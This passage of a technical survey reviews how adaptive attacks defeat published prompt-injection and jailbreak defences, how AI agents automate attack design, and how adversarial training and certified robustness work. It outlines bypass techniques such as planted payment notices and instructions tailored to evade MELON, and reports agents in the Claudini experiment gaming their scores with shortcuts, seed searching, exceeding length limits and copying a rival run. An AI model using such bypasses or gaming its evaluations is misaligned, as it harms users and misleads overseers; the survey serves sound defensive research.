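Much of this was forgotten when attention moved to chatbots and agents. Designers tested new defences on fixed collections of known jailbreaks and injections, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a study of such defences at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They think this testing was worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier. They took twelve published defences and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of these defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero.

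Prompting defences add text around the input. One is spotlighting, which the email contest also used. Another, RPO, adds an optimised passage of text meant to stop a model answering harmful requests. A third, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, in case the model has lost track of it. Successful injections against sandwiching presented the attacker's action as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's task, so reminding the model of that task does not help.

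A second family of defences trains the model on attacks prepared in advance. Circuit Breakers does this against jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in text that arrives as data. Adaptive attacks often got past these defences by imitating messages from the system's operator. In image models, only adversarial training that searches for new attacks as the model learns has brought meaningful robustness.

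Filters are separate programs that try to recognise an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to do this, and Model Armor is a commercial service from Google. Many of the attacks that got past them read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to stop those would also stop a lot of legitimate email.

The last family of defences relies on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input. If the key does not appear, the input has presumably taken over the model. The successful attacks left the detector's task in place but redefined its terms. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the same action appears in both runs, the planted text must have caused it. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that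 apply only in the real run. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about MELON and 95% with full details of it.

The table gives the best automated result for each defence. HarmBench is a set of requests for harmful material, and AgentDojo is a simulated office in which an agent encounters planted instructions while using tools. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo, so its column is blank for other benchmarks. The AgentDojo rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained Llama model.

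| Family | Defence | Benchmark | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | AgentDojo | 30% | 100% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Alpaca | | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 5% | 96% |
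| Filter | Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ. Forcing a model to print one chosen word, as in the StruQ test, is a different task from getting an agent to send an email. Even the AgentDojo rows differ. For Protect AI, the researchers left out some attack goals because the filter deleted the secret the attacker wanted, having wrongly flagged it as an attack.

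With Gemini, even the fixed attack got past spotlighting 28% of the time, so not all of these defences looked strong before the attacks were adapted. Against an adaptive attacker, spotlighting changed the attack success rate by only one percentage point compared with no defence.

The results on GPT-5 Mini fit badly with the claim that prompting defences add nothing. The fixed attack never worked on this model, and the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. However, results vary a lot between runs, and the search succeeded 81% of the time with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

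They also left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the attack could not have succeeded on most of the chosen tasks. The twelve defences are therefore not a sample of all those available.

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human attack contest, and at least one person beat each of the 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios shared with the search attack, the contestants succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

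The contest also shows that a raw success rate means little when attackers choose their own targets and effort. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The difference is probably because different people, with different amounts of practice, made the two sets of submissions, not because spotlighting helped the attackers.

### Could a real attacker do this?

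Researchers test defences using model weights, computing power and detailed feedback that a criminal may not have, so a defence that fails their tests might still work against real attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues raise this objection in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*.

This objection has weakened for gradients, because attackers of language models do better without them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared greedy coordinate gradient with a black-box search on 80 pairs of user task and attack goal. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, the search succeeded 45.2% of the time and the gradient method 24.1%.

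Nasr and colleagues justify their use of computing power by saying they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. Security researchers normally assume a well-equipped attacker. A defence may legitimately rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it takes far more computing power than an attacker could buy. An attacker can buy a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Their budgets were also modest. When the search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

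*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that commercial services limit how fast a customer can send requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending attacks. These limits are an obstacle to jailbreaks, but less of one to prompt injection if the attacker can test the attack on their own agent, using the same model and defence, and plant only the finished text.

The attacker seems to need access to the target model. Most of the winning sequences that Jain and colleagues collected failed on other models, and Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Even with direct access to GPT-5, their search succeeded in only about 5% of attempts.

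The objection is hardest to dismiss on feedback, because no real filter reports its confidence to the person trying to fool it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that gets almost no feedback and does not know which defence is running or what the user will ask. In each of six rounds, the attacker plants a text, learns only how many times it worked, as a thief might by counting payments arriving in an account, and revises it.

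With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against Protect AI's filter from 7.2% to 15.4%. In one case, the agent was paying a bill, and the planted text was an ordinary-looking notice that gave the attacker's account as the new one for payments. None of it read as an order, and PIGuard let it through unchanged. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker more information, including PIGuard's own scores, the success rate fell to 23.4% because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that no longer persuaded the agent.

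These rates are well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues recorded against PIGuard, though the models and tasks were different. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the weaker attacker got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, and Progent both restrict what the agent may do. The attacker succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. The objection therefore has some merit regarding the size of the numbers, but it does not show that the original tests were right to put PIGuard's failure rate at zero.

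Ma and colleagues found that attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to outside material. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request spelled everything out, and 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to a document, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Only four of the 57 requests were of the second kind, so the 54.2% figure is uncertain. The same pattern appeared without any defence.

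### AI systems that devise the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, a shortage of skilled people will limit how many are built. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can build these attacks. An agent receives the paper describing an image defence, along with its code, and must write a program that produces images the defended classifier gets wrong. Scoring requires no human judgement, because running the classifier on the images shows whether the attack worked.

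The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research and 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Claude Opus 4, the score rose only from 75% to 79% on the exercises, but from 13% to 30% on the real defences.

Part of the difficulty is old and untidy software. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable defences and, after spending a few hours on each, could get the code from only 46 papers to run. The agents may also have read published attacks on some of these defences during training, but giving them the relevant attack paper did not help much. These results date from 2025, and stronger models now exist.

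*Claudini* (2026) reports a more ambitious experiment, in which AI agents tried to invent better attack algorithms. An agent started with more than thirty published gradient methods and their results. It wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 dangerous requests the agent had not seen, the best published method fooled the model 48% of the time, and the best new method did so 80% of the time.

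The agents also developed methods on three small, unrelated models, where the task was to make the models output random strings of tokens. Although these methods weren't designed for MetaSecAlign, the best of them made it print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older method after careful tuning. This weakens the 2020 conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues, because a better general-purpose optimiser succeeded where they thought an expert would need to study the particular defence. The methods need the model's weights, so an outsider could use them directly only on models whose weights are public.

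Most of the progress came from recombining published ideas and adjusting settings. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse when it started with one old method instead of the full collection, even though it could search the internet. People also intervened. They changed the target model when progress stalled, told GPT-5.5 to stop using a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better attack, and halted a run in which an agent had begun copying from a rival on the same machines. Late in another run, Claude started searching for lucky random seeds and lengthening the attack string beyond the limit. This improved its training score but not its results on new requests, and Nasr and colleagues had the same problem with scores.

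*AutoRISE* (2026) tests how much freedom such an agent needs. An agent that could rewrite its whole attack program did better than one that chose from a library of strategies, which in turn did better than one that could only adjust settings. The comparison used a single target, GPT-4.1, but the strategies the agent found worked on models from five families. A defender who tests only against a fixed attack program is therefore preparing for a weaker attacker, even if the program revises its prompts after every failure.

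## Training models to resist attack

A developer can use a good attack program to train a model as well as test it. In adversarial training, the program attacks the model during training, and the attacks it finds become training examples. Unlike most image defences of the 2010s, adversarial training has kept nearly all the robustness its early users measured. Companies now use versions of it on their agents.

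### One training step

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* states the goal as finding the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Training minimises a new form of the worst-case rate R_ε(f), in which S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to a picture x. A loss L, which grows as the network gives the correct label y less probability, replaces the count of errors because a count provides no gradient to follow. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss (the inner problem), and the defender trains the network to minimise that maximum (the outer problem).

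Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Leaving out some refinements, each training step begins with a batch of 1,024 pictures, and the program starts each search at a random point within 8 brightness levels (out of 255) of the original. It then makes ten moves of the repeated gradient attack, changing every pixel by 2 levels per move, enough in total for a pixel to cross its whole permitted range. Finally, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels, and discards those pictures.

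Correcting the network on the worst input is a sound way to lower the worst-case loss. At a peak, moving the input slightly barely changes the loss, so a small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss about as much as it affects the loss at that input. This argument assumes that the search has found the highest peak, but a network's loss has many peaks. The 2017 paper tested this assumption by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. The paper therefore conjectured that a network that resists this search will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

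Training on a stored list of attacks leaves out the inner maximum. Each stored picture was a bad input for some earlier network, but a few updates change the weights, and with them the worst inputs. The network can then score perfectly on the list while making new mistakes on inputs the list doesn't cover. Searching again at every step finds these new mistakes, as long as they are inside S.

### What it achieves on images

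RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image defences with a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, and lowers a defence's score if anyone finds a better attack. The figures below come from its CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026, where an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 brightness steps.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
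| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| The 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best without extra training pictures | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Best from 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2017 paper reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and years of better attacks have lowered that by only about two points. By contrast, k-Winners-Take-All, the defence designed to hide its gradients, is at 7.4%.

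The top network's ordinary accuracy is only about one point below the undefended network's, but this understates the loss from the defense because the top network is much larger and trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. Without extra pictures, the gap is nearly nine points. Harder problems are much further from being solved. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best network on RobustBench gets 42.66% right under attack and 75.22% without one.

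The inner search is expensive too. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of a training step with a ten-move search at nine times that of an ordinary step. In 2024 they also tried to estimate how far more computing could take the method, by fitting a formula of this kind to many training runs:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays constant, which limits accuracy under attack to about 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Their own best network had taken a little over 10²¹ operations.

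People also scored only about 90% in their small test, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the benchmark, not the networks. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude also means assuming that nobody finds a better method. Two years later, nobody had beaten their network on the leaderboard, though that may partly be because researchers had moved on to language models.

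All these figures apply only to changes inside S. A sticker covering a 5 × 5 square of a CIFAR-10 picture alters only 2.4% of the pixels, but it can change them by far more than 8 brightness steps, so the search used in training never covered anything like it. Robustness to small changes also doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds of change. For example, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network much worse at handling severe changes of contrast.

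### The Go programs

The rules of the board game Go define what an attacker may do, so nobody has to guess at S. Go programs also learn by playing against themselves, which is a kind of adversarial training, and the best programs play far better than any person. Training should therefore be at least as likely to produce robustness in Go as anywhere else.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker was a second program that played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

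The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo failed to detect the danger. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

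The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. Its method is simple enough that human experts learned it and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions containing such rings. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested that defence and two of their own against newly trained attackers. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

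| Defence | Attacker | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
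| Nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% | |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. In early 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to the training positions, but Tseng and colleagues still found a ring attack that beat the May version.

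After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat the attacker it had just practised against and all the earlier ones. But the new attacker in the table, which had never played the intermediate versions, found yet another ring. Testing only against the earlier attackers would therefore have made the problem look nearly solved. Human players see these rings as the same trick, and once they can defend against one, they can defend against the others. The network seems to have learned each variant separately.

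Tseng and colleagues see one possible route to success. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might cover them all. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. The 81% figure also understates how much the defence helped. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended version, while the new attacker won only 4% against the defended one. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the program searched sixteen times as many positions, so the 4% probably reflects the limits of one attacker more than the strength of the defence.

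### Why text is harder

Language models lack most of what makes adversarial training practical for image models. Ten small steps produce a strong attack on an image, but the standard gradient attack on text can take hundreds of thousands of trials, which is too many for any developer to run for every example at every training step.

It is also unclear which attacks S should contain. Counting changed words does not measure how much an attack has changed a text, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker can also write a planted email from scratch, leaving no original to compare it with. Because the set of possible attacks is open-ended, the developer takes the maximum over only the attacks that the search finds.

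Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain in *AutoPI* what goes wrong when that collection is too narrow. Let R_c be the model's chance of surviving the best attacker who uses only technique c. An attacker may choose any technique, so the model is only as robust as its lowest R_c. A test that covers only some techniques takes the minimum over fewer values, so its result can only be equal or higher. They cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a technique called turn injection. The general attacker could use turn injection too, but its search had not explored it well.

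*HarmBench* (2024) presented an early attempt at adversarial training for language models, which greatly improved robustness across a wide range of jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis note that it helped least against attacks unlike the one used in training. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which train on attacks prepared in advance, failed against adaptive attackers for much the same reason.

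OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar effort to the nine rounds of Go, but a much larger one. OpenAI trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, since a model that refuses everything is robust but useless. OpenAI used a group because, according to Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker had settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6.

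The resulting model failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. The scenarios were new, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, and KataGo also did well against the attackers it had practised on. A more demanding test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. Still, the attacker was strong. In one test, it succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

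### More attacks, weaker defence

A large collection of successful attacks may repeat the same few ideas. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how this repetition affects a model trained on such a collection. Zorz (2026) describes the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. Two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each targeted the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

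The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of tasks and the other copy on 27.5%. Both copies had been retrained, so this result does not show that retraining made the original model worse. The 40 test tasks were all chosen because simple attacks had beaten the original model on them. With so few tasks, the difference of 19 failures to 11 could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried.

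The researchers attributed the gap at least partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick everywhere. Both attackers had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it passed its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

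The two collections may also differ in ways other than repetition that could explain the result. In a more direct comparison, reported in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis found that adding attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also describe a case from Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text pasted by a user. This suggests that a model can learn where attacks usually appear without learning what makes them attacks.

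The obvious remedy is to reward the attacking model for finding new techniques. PIPETTE, a system from the November study, does this and also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept revising for about 250 tries then succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. The share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed also rose slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%.

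Damianakis and Psounis have their attacker work through a fixed catalogue of 34 techniques. Against one model, it succeeded with 31 of them, while none of three rival attackers succeeded with more than 22. Training on such a broad range of attacks would plausibly produce a better defence, but they have not trained a model on the results.

### Training the activations

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, try to get more from a small collection of attacks by changing what the model learns from each one. Their method uses pairs of prompts. One is clean, such as a plain request for bomb-making instructions, and the other is an attack built from it, such as the same request dressed up as a chemistry lesson. However different the two are, they end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which close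 the user's turn and open the model's reply. At those tokens, training minimises

Σ ‖h_θ(attack) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h_θ is the activation (the list of numbers inside the network) of the model in training, h₀ is that of the original model, and the sum runs over every layer and every shared token. The model should thus begin its reply in nearly the same internal state whether or not the attack is there. It would refuse the bare request, so it should refuse the disguised one. With prompt injection, the clean version is the task without the planted instruction, and the model should carry on as if the instruction were absent.

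The obvious alternative is to train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer it gave to the clean prompt word for word. Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models (models that write out their thinking before they answer) with each method on the same data, which contained 500 simple injections or about 100 jailbreaks per model. They then trained a new attacker against each defended model with reinforcement learning. Against undefended models, attackers trained this way succeeded almost every time.

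On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, a fixed set of injections succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on words and 29.6% after training on activations. The adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time after training on words and 37.0% after training on activations, so a developer who relied on the fixed test would have picked the weaker defence. Activation training also did better under adaptive injection attacks on three of the other models, though on one of those, Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither method worked well. On Phi-4-reasoning, the model trained on words was more robust but performed much worse on ordinary tasks. Jailbreak results were better, with the adaptive attacker's success rate falling close to zero on three of the five models.

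These are good results for so little data, but the injection test was narrow. The attacker only had to make the model print the word "Hacked" in a single exchange, and the test didn't involve agents using tools. The defence against jailbreaks also seems to amount to shifting the activations in roughly one direction. Shah and colleagues could switch it off by subtracting that direction, and presumably anyone with the weights could do the same.

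### Thinking for longer

Letting a reasoning model think for longer before it acts is a defence that needs no attacks in training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more compute on their answers.

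Extra thinking helped much less when a harmful request was worded so that it was unclear whether the rules forbade it, since a model can reason at length about an ambiguous rule and still reach the wrong conclusion. An attacker can also target the thinking itself by getting the model to cut it short or spend it on something unproductive.

Similarly, in Go, deeper search made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the ring attack. Search helps only if the program correctly evaluates the positions it reaches, and KataGo misjudged positions with rings.

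Later work has added to the doubts about reasoning. Shah and colleagues point to studies in which models recognised a request as harmful early in their reasoning, then reasoned their way to seeing it as harmless. Other attacks make a model reason for so long that it becomes less likely to refuse. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, named after the term for a model's written reasoning. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 after further training. Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a passage, written by the undefended model, that went along with the harmful request. In their example, the model trained on activations still refused, but the one trained on words complied.

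What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. The 2026 paper on task alignment trains an agent to check whether an action belongs to the user's task, instead of looking for signs of an attack. However an attacker words an injection, it still has to call for an action the user did not ask for. Adding this check to training on attacks cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 19.6% to 4.19% and made the agent slightly better at its ordinary work. The success rate of an adaptive search fell by a much smaller proportion, from 40.0% to 27.5%.

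## What can and cannot be proved about robustness

The success rate of an adaptive search shows only what that search could find, and a better attacker may succeed more often. The figures for adversarial training have the same weakness. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### What a certificate covers

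For an image classifier f, a certificate of radius R for a picture x guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance R of x. The distance is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the training data and the proof, because it covers every picture within that distance.

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can have a certificate for "dog". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. A missing certificate doesn't mean an attack exists, since the proof method may be too weak to rule one out.

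Checking exactly whether an ordinary network is robust is impractical. For a common type of network, deciding whether any change within the radius alters the answer is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Most certified defences for large models start from a classifier whose robustness is easy to prove.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can do this with any classifier. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has probability pA and the runner-up pB, the result of the vote cannot change within a radius of

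R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function that Ford and colleagues used. Take σ = 0.5, on a scale where each number in the picture runs from 0 to 1, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, and R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so a label given to nearly all the copies in the old cloud must also be given to a good part of the new one. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. In that case, a label that starts with 99% of the vote falls to 63% after a shift of length 1 and to 50% after a shift of length 1.16. Ford and colleagues used the same flat boundary to estimate how far an ordinary network is from its nearest error. For the voting classifier, this estimate becomes a guarantee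 because no other boundary can be worse.

For an image of 3,072 numbers, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, which is 24 times the certified radius. The noise can be this much longer than the radius because it is spread over thousands of directions, and its standard deviation in the one direction the attacker chooses is only 0.5.

A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the picture, alters each number by about 5 of its 255 brightness levels. The RobustBench attack may alter every number by up to 8 levels, a length of up to 1.74, so this certificate does not cover all such changes. It does cover changing any single number to any value, which RobustBench forbids.

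The certified radius is also measured from the picture the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have changed. If the decision boundary is flat and the original picture lies 1.16 from it, a change of 2.33 can move the picture equally far past the boundary, where the classifier gives the wrong label with a certified radius of 1.16. Spread evenly, that change is about 11 brightness levels for each number in the picture. A certificate therefore doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the picture.

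### The price of the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, this took 110 seconds per picture on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way takes more than 1,500 hours of processor time.

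The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if every copy receives the same label, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of only about 3.2σ at the usual confidence level, and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

The usual confidence level allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this too high for security-critical uses. Their objection has some force against a persistent attacker. If the system draws fresh noise each time, an attacker who submits the same picture 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. The noise must also be unpredictable to the attacker, like the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

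An attacker can also make the system decline to answer without making its certificate false. Cohen and colleagues note that moving a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius may leave the vote nearly tied, in which case the system often gives no answer.

Accuracy has improved much since 2019, mainly because defenders now remove the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an existing image generator, used as the denoiser, with an existing classifier. It certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) also trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and reached 74%, which appears to be among the highest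 results so far. That result comes from only 100 pictures, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Each picture needed 10,000 passes through both the denoiser and the classifier.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ask in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* whether a weaker guarantee might be enough. They replace the full certificate with a test that takes less computation, and calibrate it on a sample of ordinary pictures so that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs pass the test after an attacker has changed their label. At a radius of 0.14, the test certified 56% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It needed 51 passes per picture instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were for choosing the label.

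The guarantee allows the attacker to make any change within the radius, but it assumes that the original pictures come from the same source as the calibration sample. An attacker who can choose the original could look for pictures on which the low-compute test fails and submit only those, and a guarantee about the average picture would then offer little protection.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

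Another kind of certificate uses the network's Lipschitz constant, and requires no noise and only one pass through the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a network's scores have a known L, and the top score leads the next by a margin M, no change to the input shorter than M/(L√2) can alter the label.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a picture with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34 on the same picture, which was enough to certify its label within a radius of 0.24.

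Builders of such networks usually limit each layer's constant L to 1, since the whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Hu and colleagues use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training. They scaled this design to two billion weights. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at different radii.

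| Method | Passes per picture | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Smoothing with a cleaner, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Limited sensitivity, Hu and colleagues | 1 | | 22.4% | | |

The network with limited sensitivity needs far less computation to run, and its certificates have no sampling error, but it loses a lot of accuracy. Even without an attack, it labelled only 41% of pictures correctly. A version trained for the much smaller radius of 0.14 labelled 57% correctly and certified 41.2%.

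This approach doesn't transfer easily to language models. Most of them are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

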